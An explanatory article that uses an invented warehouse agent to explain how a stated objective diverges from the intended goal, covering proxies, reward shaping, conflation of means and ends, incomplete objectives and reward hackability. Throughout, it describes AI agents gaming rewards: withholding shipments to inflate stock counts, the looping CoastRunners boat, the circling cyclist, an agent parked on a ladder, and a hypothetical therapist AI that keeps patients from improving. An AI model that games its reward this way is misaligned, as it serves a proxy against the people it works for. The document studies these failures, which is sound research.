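# When a warehouse agent maximises stock instead of safe deliveries: how a stated objective departs from the intended goal

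## The warehouse example and the terms it needs

The stated objective of an automated decision-making system is the quantity its designers tell it or train it to maximise. The intended goal is what the people who deploy the system want from it. Designers can seldom write the intended goal in a form that a computer can score, so they write something close to it. The gap between the stated objective and the intended goal is a central subject of AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause unintended harm and how people might prevent it.

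Suppose an automated agent runs a warehouse. The owner wants goods to reach customers without injury or damage, at reasonable cost, but the agent maximises the number of units in the building. The example is invented, and as of October 2026 there is no known report of a real system with that instruction. It is useful because readers can check every number in it by hand.

### Agent, reward and policy

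The terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) explain them for business problems such as scheduling and stock control in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*. The program that makes the decisions is called the agent. At each step it receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. In the warehouse, a step is a day, the state is the stock on the shelves and the orders waiting, and the actions are how much to buy and how much to ship.

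A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. It can be as simple as "top the shelves up to 100 every morning", or it can be a neural network that gives every possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent accumulates more reward. Stappert and colleagues add up the rewards with a discount, so that later ones may count for less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use the long-run average instead:

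$$\text{average reward of } \pi = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n \mid \pi]}{n}$$

Here $R_1, \dots, R_n$ are the rewards on days 1 to $n$, and $\mathbb{E}[\dots \mid \pi]$ is the expected value of their sum when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The average suits a warehouse that stays open indefinitely, because one-off events such as the first filling of the shelves do not affect it. A policy with a higher average ranks higher. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the ranking, so an owner cannot fix a bad reward by making it smaller.

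The owner's wishes affect the agent only through the reward and any limits on its actions. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three descriptions of what a system is for. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, the design specification is what the designer builds in, and the revealed specification is what the system does in use. The first two correspond to the intended goal and the stated objective, which in the warehouse are safe delivery and units in stock. The revealed specification is a full building and whatever does or doesn't happen at the loading dock. The owner sees only the revealed specification, and cannot tell from a full building alone which fault caused it.

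### Why stock is a tempting proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer uses in place of the intended goal, in this case the number of units in stock. Rudner and Toner give several reasons why a good objective is hard to write. Some goals are hard to express as simple equations, and "without injury or damage, at reasonable cost" has several parts with no agreed way to trade them off. Machine learning systems also struggle with objectives that take time or a chain of decisions to reach, and a delivery comes at the end of a chain that began with a purchase order, perhaps weeks earlier. A stock count avoids both difficulties because it is a single number, available every night. Such frequent rewards also speed up learning, which is why, as Marklund and colleagues observe, designers commonly add them by hand.

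Staff can recount a shelf in minutes, but finding out whether last week's parcels arrived intact takes much longer. Even so, counting stock can go wrong. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* that Starbucks dropped an automated inventory system within months because it miscounted what the coffee shops held and slowed the baristas down.

Stock also indicates how well a warehouse serves its customers. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes a typical inventory problem, in which the business loses any demand it cannot meet that day, loses some future custom as well, and pays to store unsold goods. Suppose the warehouse ships every order it can. If it opens with $S$ units and customers ask for $D$, it ships the smaller of the two numbers, and $\max(S-D, 0)$ units remain overnight. If even one unit is left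 at closing time, $S$ was larger than $D$ and every order was filled. An empty shelf may mean either that stock matched demand exactly or that some orders went unfilled.

In this example, demand is 5 units on half the days and 15 on the other half. Each delivery is worth 1 to the owner, and each unit left overnight incurs a holding cost of 0.01. If the owner opens every day with 10 units, the product sells out on the busy days and 5 orders are turned away. The stockout rate, the share of days on which a product runs out, is then one half. Overnight stock averages 2.5 units, and the owner makes an average of 7.475 a day. If the owner opens with 20 units instead, the product never runs out, average overnight stock rises to 10 units, and the owner makes an average of 9.9 a day. A manager who compared these two stock levels could reasonably conclude that more stock means better service.

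The relation holds only up to an opening stock of 15, which is enough for the busiest day and gives the owner a peak value of 9.95. Each extra unit beyond that raises the proxy but lowers the owner's value by 0.01. With 100 units each morning, overnight stock averages 90 and the owner's value is 9.1.

### Three policies in numbers

The arithmetic is simpler if demand does not vary, so fix it at 10 units a day. The warehouse holds at most 100 units. Each delivery is worth 1 after the owner has paid for the goods, and holding cost is again 0.01 per unit per night. New stock arrives in the morning, shipments leave during the day, and the proxy is the count at night. "True value" here means deliveries minus holding cost; injuries and breakages are part of the intended goal too, but they do not enter these sums. Once each policy has settled into a routine, a day looks like this:

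| Policy | Units shipped | Overnight stock (proxy) | Holding cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 10 each morning, ship 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Refill to 100 each morning, ship 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| Keep 100 in stock, ship nothing | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | −1 |

The proxy and the true value rank the three policies in the table in opposite orders. This is an example of objective misspecification, in which a stated objective ranks some outcomes differently from the intended goal. An agent that maximises overnight stock fills the building once and then neither buys nor ships anything, while the owner pays 1 a day to store goods that nobody receives.

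Most of the loss comes from the last 10 units of stock. Raising the proxy from 0 to 90 loses the owner 0.9 a day, or 0.01 per unit. Raising it from 90 to 100 loses another 10.1, or 1.01 per unit, because each of those units is a missed delivery as well as a night's storage. A trial that stopped at 90 units would have shown a small storage cost and no missed deliveries.

The worst outcome depends on the assumption that suppliers do not deliver in the evening. If they did, the agent could ship 10 units, refill before the count and still record 100. True value would be 9, and the proxy would be the same as if the agent had shipped nothing. An agent that maximised the proxy would then have no reason to withhold goods or to send them.

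### What the agent controls

The second and third policies differ in who decides about shipments. If the agent only places orders with suppliers, while staff dispatch goods as customers ask for them, the most overnight stock it can reach is 90. This wastes money, and the owner loses 0.9 out of a possible 10. If the same agent, with the same objective, also controls dispatch, it can reach 100 by stopping deliveries, which shuts the business down, and the owner loses 11.

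Control over dispatch also removes the reason stock was an attractive proxy. As long as the warehouse ships every order it can, leftover stock proves that customers received their goods. But an agent that decides what to ship can end the day with 100 units on the shelves and 10 orders unfilled.

We therefore can't judge how much harm a proxy can do without a list of the agent's actions. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) deliberately left the cost of deliveries out of the reward for an inventory simulation. They set out to correct one unwanted behaviour, ordering more than five times in a week, which wastes money. The agent in *Storehouse* (2022), a warehouse simulator, does carry goods out to the delivery points, and its reward covers this task. It receives −0.9 for idling while items are ready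 to go, and between −0.5 and 0 for delivering one, with 0 for the oldest box available. Collecting goods at the entrance earns no special reward. Since no reward is above zero, the agent does best by keeping goods moving out.

Mondaq's *Agentic AI Liability In Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, an article on legal risk for manufacturers, reports that the newest commercial agents already place purchase orders, set reserve stock levels, choose carriers and re-route shipments, often with little or no human approval. It recommends limits on their authority.

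One way to impose such a limit is an action mask, a function that marks each action in each state as allowed (1) or forbidden (0). Stappert and colleagues mention two that would fit a warehouse: forbid reordering when the inventory is full, and cap new stock at twice the previous period's demand. Neither would help this owner much. An agent that ships 10 units a day starts every morning with 90 on the shelves, so the first mask never applies. The second limits purchases to 20 units a day, so an empty warehouse takes nine days to fill instead of one, but after that the agent needs only 10 units a day and the cap has no effect. A mask on dispatch that stopped the agent from holding goods back while an order is waiting would help far more, because it would rule out the third policy and keep the owner's loss from exceeding 0.9. However, it would need an exception for damaged units, and Stappert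 and colleagues warn that masks can be too restrictive.

### Full warehouses with other causes

Real warehouses also overfill, though for other reasons. The closest reported case is the American retailer Target's failed expansion into Canada. Castaldo reconstructed it in *The Last Days of Target*, written for the magazine Canadian Business, from interviews with close to 30 former employees. By autumn 2013 the company's three distribution centres, about four million square feet in all, were overflowing. Trucks waited in the yards and the company rented extra storage, while shoppers found empty shelves.

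In Castaldo's account, the causes were bad forecasts and bad data. Buyers relied on wildly optimistic sales projections from headquarters. Product records were so unreliable that the warehouse software could not process some of the goods that arrived. An internal team put the records' accuracy at about 30%, compared with 98% or 99% in the United States. A stock measure played a smaller part. Managers judged business analysts by the percentage of their products in stock, and some analysts switched off the function that reported items as missing.

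AI agents have overbought too. Tom Ryan reported in RetailWire that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on real tasks, gave an agent named Luna a budget of $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Accounting Today headlined its article *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays that an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs for the same company's café there, whose kitchen had no stove. Surplus candles reduce profit, so Luna's stated objective is unlikely to explain them, and the eggs look like a lack of skill.

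A stockroom full of candles looks much the same whatever put them there. At least five distinct faults could fill the warehouse of the example:

- The owner may value stock only as a means to deliveries and yet reward it as an end in itself, the confusion that Marklund and colleagues analyse.
- The stated objective may cover only part of what the owner values, the situation modelled in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, so that an agent whose reward counts filled orders and omits storage costs has no reason to stop buying.
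- The agent may engage in specification gaming, which Google DeepMind (2020) describes as exploiting a loophole at the expense of the intended outcome, for instance by holding shipments back until the nightly count is over.
- Goal misgeneralisation may occur: an agent with a correct reward for deliveries learns to keep the shelves full, because the two went together in training, and continues after a distribution shift (a difference between the situations of training and those of use) has separated them.
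- The agent may pursue the right goal and forecast demand badly, as Target's buyers did, which is a capability failure.

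## Rewarding a means as though it were the end

A full warehouse is useful because it makes deliveries possible. If the owner rewards the agent for the full warehouse itself, the reward treats a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues show that in some environments a small reward for stock can stop deliveries altogether, even though each delivery still earns its full reward. The agent learns to pursue what it is rewarded for, so this is not goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

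### Reward and value

The argument depends on the difference between the reward of a state and its value. The reward is what the agent receives for one day in that state. The value also counts what is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues measure it against $r_*$, the highest long-run average reward that any policy can reach:

$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathbb{E}\left[(r(S_0) - r_*) + \gamma\,(r(S_1) - r_*) + \gamma^2\,(r(S_2) - r_*) + \dots \mid \pi_*,\ S_0 = s\right]$$

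Here $\pi_*$ is the best policy, $S_t$ is the state on day $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that approaches 1. To find the value of a state, start there, follow the best policy, and add up how far each day's reward lies above or below the average. (The "true value" in the earlier table was one day's reward to the owner, so it is not a value in this sense.)

A means to an end often has a low reward but a high value. For example, storing goods costs money, but a full warehouse is one step away from a delivery.

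### A three-state warehouse

Marklund and colleagues' example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In warehouse terms, the common state is restocking, the means is a full warehouse, and the end is a completed delivery that empties the building. The reward is 0 for a day of restocking, −1 for a day with a full warehouse, and a large positive number $M$ for a delivery.

If the agent chooses "move" while restocking, the warehouse becomes full with probability $\epsilon$; otherwise, restocking continues. Choosing "move" in a full warehouse always leads to a delivery, after which the agent returns to restocking. The agent can keep the warehouse full indefinitely by choosing "stay".

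When $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, restocking lasts 100 days on average. With one day full and one day delivering, a cycle takes 102 days and earns 20 − 1 = 19. An agent that always moves therefore averages 19/102, or about 0.19 a day, which is the best any policy can do. The worst policy fills the warehouse and never ships, averaging −1 a day.

| State | In the warehouse | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
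| Common state | Restocking | 0 | 0 |
| Means | Full warehouse | −1 | 18.63 |
| End | Completed delivery | 20 | 19.81 |

The table sets the value of restocking at zero because only differences in value matter. The value of a full warehouse is 18.63 higher because an agent that starts there skips 100 days of restocking on average, and on each of those days it would earn about 0.186 less than the long-run average.

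If the designer gives a full warehouse a reward of 1 instead of −1 and leaves the other two rewards unchanged, an agent that keeps delivering collects 21 per cycle, or about 0.21 a day. An agent that fills the warehouse and stays there collects 1 a day, or 102 over the same period. The second policy earns more proxy reward, but its average true reward is −1 a day.

A delivery still earns twenty times as much as a day with a full warehouse. But the agent then has to spend about 100 days restocking without reward, when it could have earned 1 a day by doing nothing.

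### How little it takes

Marklund and colleagues use the word conflation for a proxy reward that mixes value into reward. A proxy reward $\hat{r}$ conflates the two with degree $\beta$ if there are numbers $c > 0$ and $k$ such that

$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

The proxy is nearly the true reward when $\beta$ is close to 0, and it is the value function when $\beta = 1$. The constants $c$ and $k$ allow for rescaling and shifting, which don't change the ranking of policies. The proxy with rewards 0, 1 and 20 has a degree of about 0.10.

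Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that conflates reward and value to at least a fixed degree $\beta_*$, however small. If $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of −1. They prove this for $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$, which for a degree of 0.1 means a delivery worth more than 900 and a restocking time of more than 30 days.

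Those bounds are loose. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, direct calculation shows that deliveries stop once the degree of conflation passes about 0.06. Below that, the agent behaves exactly as the owner wants. The threshold is roughly $1/M + \epsilon$, so it shrinks as deliveries become more valuable and rarer. The theorem therefore means that no fixed degree of conflation is safe in all warehouses of this kind, though a small degree can be harmless in a particular one.

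The change at the threshold is abrupt. If a full warehouse earns 0.15 a day, the agent delivers and the owner gets the best possible average, but at 0.25 the agent never delivers again. A designer who tried the smaller bonus first would see no harm and might reasonably expect a slightly larger one to do only slight harm.

### Which warehouses are vulnerable

According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties make an environment sensitive to this mistake:

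- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The three-state warehouse has both. Changing the restocking time while keeping $M$ at 20 shows how much the first property matters:

| Average restocking time | True average if the agent delivers | Daily reward for a full warehouse that stops deliveries | Degree of conflation that stops deliveries |
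|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.33 | above 10 | none, since even 1 is too little |
| 10 days | 1.58 | above 1.82 | above 0.17 |
| 100 days | 0.19 | above 0.20 | above 0.06 |

The warehouse in the earlier table with daily demand of 10 units has only the second property. It can hold 100 units indefinitely at a loss of 1 a day, far below its best average of 10. But it can restock every morning and ship every day, so its high rewards are always available.

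Suppose the designer adds a bonus for each unit in stock overnight. Once the bonus exceeds the holding cost of 0.01, the agent fills all the spare space, which costs the owner 0.9 a day. The agent stops shipping only if the bonus exceeds 1.01 per unit, which is more than a delivery is worth. A bonus between these two values costs this warehouse 9% of its earnings, whereas the same mistake shuts down the three-state warehouse.

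A depot that waits months for each consignment and then ships it all at once would be closer to the three-state example. Even there, the agent can do the worst damage only if it controls dispatch, because otherwise it cannot "stay".

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more complex environments that have the two properties, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also concede that their definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

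### How the error enters

Designers often reward a means as though it were the end when they add bonuses for progress to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people do this. All had experience with reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students.

The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, so drinking was a means to the end of eating. Participants set a reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest reward, 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, would have worked with every available learning algorithm, yet 97% of participants shaped the reward.

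Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. One participant's reward made it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever. Booth and colleagues attribute such errors to participants' tendency to rate how good each state was to be in, which 83% did, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over time.

The distance between food and water also mattered. When they were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but when they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. This fits the first property that Marklund and colleagues identify, since food that is further away is harder to revisit. However, the result comes from one toy task, and the participants had an hour.

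Designers who learn the reward from people's choices can introduce the same error without writing any bonus. In the method of Christiano and colleagues (2017), a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and a program fits rewards to the choices on the assumption that the person chose the clip that contained more reward. But people also consider what will happen after the clip ends. An owner may prefer a clip that ends with a full warehouse because they expect deliveries to follow, and the program may then assign the reward to the stock itself.

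Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding the value of the last state to the rewards in the clip. Suppose both clips start in the same state and last one step, one ending in state $s$ and the other in $s'$. The starting reward cancels out, and the probabilities of choosing the first clip are

$$\text{actual: } \sigma\left(V_*(s) - V_*(s')\right) \qquad \text{assumed: } \sigma\left(\hat{r}(s) - \hat{r}(s')\right)$$

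where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a difference into a probability. The program can match the choices only if $\hat{r}$ equals $V_*$ plus a constant. This is Theorem 2, and it requires unlimited data and comparisons that link every state to every other. The result is conflation of degree 1.

In the three-state warehouse, an owner who compares "still full" with "delivered" picks the delivery about 77% of the time. The learned rewards, shown in the value column, are 0, 18.63 and 19.81. They rank the three states sensibly, with delivery highest, but the gap between a delivery and a full warehouse has shrunk from 21 to 1.19, so an agent that stays put earns 18.63 a day and one that delivers earns about 0.38. Theorem 3 gives the general condition for this outcome, $M > (1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. For $\epsilon = 1/100$, any delivery worth more than about 1.01 meets this condition,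 and a delivery worth less than 1 would not cover its storage cost.

The model of the person is an assumption, and in practice clips run for more than one step. Marklund and colleagues expect the program to recover a mixture of reward and value from longer clips, which in their example can still be enough.

It might help to ask people about actions instead of states. In a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, the reward was the optimal advantage, meaning how far an action falls short of the best one available. In a full warehouse, shipping would score 0 and staying −1.19, so the agent would gain nothing by waiting. This reward preserves the best policies when it is exact, but when Knox and colleagues learned it only approximately, their agents did poorly.

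### A boat, a bicycle and a ladder

The best-known cases are years old and come from games and simulations. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the race, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players on average. The game already rewarded the means, hitting targets, and OpenAI adopted its score on the assumption that it would reflect progress in the race.

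In the bicycle case, the researchers chose the bonus themselves. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. Marklund and colleagues write that the cyclist rode in circles around the goal, but according to the original passage, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

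Klassen reduces the problem to a line of states. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. A step forward therefore gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so a cyclist that keeps going back and forth gains 1 per round trip and eventually collects more than 100.

The closest match to the theorem is a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. In a video that Marklund and colleagues cite, the learned reward rises as the agent climbs, and the agent then stays at the top rung. It can return to that rung any number of times, but completing the level ends the game and all further reward. In Private Eye, another agent walked left and right under a suspect's window instead of catching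 him.

Nobody was harmed in these cases, and a person watching the screen could see at once that something was wrong. Marklund and colleagues worry about similar failures that are harder to notice. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that is rewarded each time it gets a patient to resist a compulsion briefly, such as for a minute. A cured patient would leave and generate no more reward, so the system might keep asking for short abstentions and never build up to longer ones. A provider who noticed could fix this, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step.

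### A bonus that the agent has to repay

Designers can reward progress without changing the best policy if they take the bonus back when the progress is undone or used up. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the exact form. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

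$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With long-run averages there is no discount, so $\gamma = 1$ and the bonus is just the change in potential.

In the warehouse with daily demand of 10, one designer gives the agent a reward of 2 for every unit in stock each night. Another sets the potential at 2 per unit, so the agent gains 2 for each unit that arrives and loses 2 for each unit that leaves.

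| Policy | True average | With 2 per unit per night | With 2 per unit, repaid on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 10 each morning, ship 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Refill to 100 each morning, ship 10 | 9.1 | 189.1 | 9.1 |
| Keep 100 in stock, ship nothing | −1 | 199 | −1 |

The nightly bonus makes hoarding the best policy, while the repayable bonus leaves all three averages unchanged. An agent that fills the building and stops collects 200 once, and the effect on its average shrinks towards zero as the days pass. An agent that ships 10 units a day receives 20 each morning and gives it back by evening. After any number of days, the repayable bonuses add up to the current potential minus the starting potential, which can never exceed 200 in this building.

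With discounting, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy, where $s_0$ is the starting state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that this does not mean a loop contains no bonuses. Individual steps in the loop can still give large bonuses, but repeating the loop cannot raise the total.

The potential must also be zero when a task ends. Otherwise, an agent scored over one year would keep the bonus for any stock left on the last night, so it would buy 90 extra units that morning to collect a bonus of 180. The owner can prevent this by deducting the bonus for any remaining stock at the end of the year.

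Ng and colleagues also show that no other kind of added bonus is safe in general unless the designer knows more about the environment. For instance, a nightly bonus of 0.005 per unit would do no harm in this warehouse because the holding cost is higher, but the designer would need to know the holding cost to rely on that.

A good potential estimates how promising each state is, and Klassen notes that the value function $V_*$ would be ideal. The same function stops all deliveries when it is used as the reward. Used as a potential in the three-state warehouse, it gives every day under the best policy, including restocking days, an expected reward of about 0.19, while a day of staying full still earns −1. The agent no longer has to wait for a delivery to learn that shipping was right. Such a bonus leaves the agent's goal unchanged, and Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization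 are Equivalent*, proved that it has the same effect on learning as giving the agent different initial estimates of how well each action will turn out.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two kinds of bonus on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind sped up learning only marginally. But it was much less sensitive to the size of the bonus. This matters in the warehouse, where a slightly larger nightly bonus can end all deliveries.

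The method also needs a correct reward to add the bonus to. A designer who writes bonuses by hand can keep them separate from the reward for deliveries, but a reward learned from the owner's choices already mixes the two, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone will be able to separate them perfectly. If the reward for deliveries ignores broken goods, the best policy will ignore them too, and a potential-based bonus will not change that.

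## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Removing every bonus for stock would not protect the things that an objective leaves out. An agent rewarded only for deliveries has a reason to cut back on careful handling if it takes time that could go into more deliveries. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell find that, under fairly general conditions, an agent that keeps maximising an incomplete objective eventually makes its owner arbitrarily worse off.

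### Several goods and one budget

Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, each a number that measures something the owner values. The owner's utility $U(s)$ corresponds to true value and rises with every attribute. A cost function $C(s)$ also rises with every attribute, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible. Once the agent reaches $C(s) = 0$, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute $i$ also has a lower bound $b_i$.

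The owner gives the agent a proxy that depends on fewer than $L$ attributes. The agent then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the budget allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the agent does this.

According to their Theorem 1, if the agent settles in a final state, every omitted attribute has reached its lower bound. If one were still above its lower bound, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy. The state would therefore not be final.

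This need not be a disaster, since the omitted attributes may matter little. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which it is one:

- For every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either infeasible or worse than $u$.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound, so that the situation becomes bad before the attribute runs out.

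Utility then ends up at or below $u$, however low $u$ is. This holds for every continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with those it includes. Compactness is also necessary for a guarantee this broad. Without it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that an agent maximises while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Diminishing returns are the typical reason for compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of extra cost:

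$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

If sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows, and tends to zero, the set is compact. (The proof also requires that utility and cost are sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and that the cost of an extra unit stays above some positive minimum.)

### Twelve hours of staff time

Suppose the warehouse has 12 staff hours a day to divide among stock work, delivery and safety checks. Safety checks here represent everything that prevents injury and damage. True value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each activity. The logarithms give each activity diminishing returns, since going from 1 hour to 2 adds as much value as going from 5 to 10. The proxy counts only the hours spent on stock work.

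| Stock (proxy) | Delivery | Safety checks | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.16 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 3.47 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.01 |

Raising the proxy helps at first because stock work is scarce. At the start, extra stock work adds 1 unit of value per hour, while delivery and checks each add only 0.18. At 4 hours each, all three rates are 0.25 and true value is at its peak. After that, moving more time to stock work loses more value than it adds, and a little past 8 hours of stock work, the owner is worse off than at the start.

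The agent can go further than the last row. If it cuts delivery and checks to 36 seconds each, true value falls to −6.73, and it has no lower limit as those times approach zero. (Theorem 2 assumes attributes that can take any value, positive or negative, so to fit the example to it exactly, treat the logarithm of the hours as the attribute.)

The table also assumes that the agent takes time equally from delivery and checks, although an equal split does not raise the proxy score. If the agent takes time only from checks, true value is back at 3.41 when stock reaches 5.5 hours and checks fall to one hour. Moving another half hour from checks to stock lowers true value to 2.80. Delivery time stays the same throughout, so a manager who watched only deliveries would see no change.

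Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the same rise and fall in a model of a content feed, where the designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Overall utility eventually drops below its starting level, whichever two of the four they include in the proxy.

### Goodhart's law

This rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

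A manager's records from days with 1 to 4 hours of stock work would show true value rising with those hours every time. The records would be accurate, but they would include no days with 8 or 11 hours, the kind a maximising agent produces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a correlation between proxy and goal under past conditions does not show that the policy with the highest proxy also serves the goal best. It also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce true value.

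Trained models show a similar pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high proxy reward corresponds to real quality early in training, but the score depends mostly on superficial features once the model produces outputs unlike those the proxy was built on. Sometimes quality does not improve even early on. In the legal-reasoning experiment of *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

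### Can a proxy be safe to maximise?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when maximising a proxy must go wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it cannot. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

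where $J$ is the expected total reward of a policy. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an agent that raises it can never make things worse. Ties do no harm, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to policies that differ in true value.

The number of units in stock overnight is a hackable proxy. Of the three warehouse policies in the first table, stocking and shipping 10 units a day has the highest true value (10), followed by refilling to 100 and shipping 10 (9.1), then keeping 100 and shipping nothing (−1). Overnight stock reverses the order of all three pairs of policies, though one reversal would be enough to make it hackable. The number of units shipped is unhackable for these three policies because it reverses no pair, although it leaves out the storage cost and so ranks the first two policies equally.

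Some omissions are harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, all equally important to the owner. A reward that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, an omission is harmless only if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room the reward counts.

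Their Theorem 2 applies to any finite set of policies in which at least two differ in how often they lead to each state and action. For any such set, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a restatement of the true reward. The number of units shipped is such a proxy for the three warehouse policies.

The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can also choose at random. Suppose it decides on the first day, with probability 0.96, to stock and ship 10 units a day, and otherwise to keep 100 in stock and ship nothing. On average it ships 9.6 units a day, for a true value of 9.56. If it switches to refilling to 100 and shipping 10 a day, it ships more, which raises the proxy, but true value falls to 9.1.

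Skalse and colleagues' main result is that when the set of policies includes every stochastic policy (one that may pick its actions at random), the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that give every policy the same score. The result also holds when the agent is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

Expected reward is an average, so choosing at random between two policies gives a score between theirs, weighted by how often each is chosen. A warehouse agent could choose this way between the best policy and the worst. Refilling to 100 has the same true value as choosing the best policy 92% of the time, but it ships as many units as choosing the best policy every time. Any mixture that chooses the best policy between 92% and 100% of the time therefore has a higher true value than refilling to 100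 but a lower proxy score. A proxy avoids such reversals only if each policy is equivalent to the same mixture under the proxy as under the true reward. This argument covers agents that can pick a policy at random on the first day and keep to it. Skalse and colleagues give a separate proof for policies that depend only on the current state.

The result is general, but it shows only that a harmful switch exists somewhere among all policies, and nobody would start from a policy that has a 4% chance of closing the warehouse. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

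### Lower bounds and the starting point

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. It is too weak in one respect, because Theorem 2 describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. If the agent had to leave two hours each for delivery and checks, it would stop at 8 hours of stock work, and the owner would have 3.47, slightly more than the 3.41 at the start.

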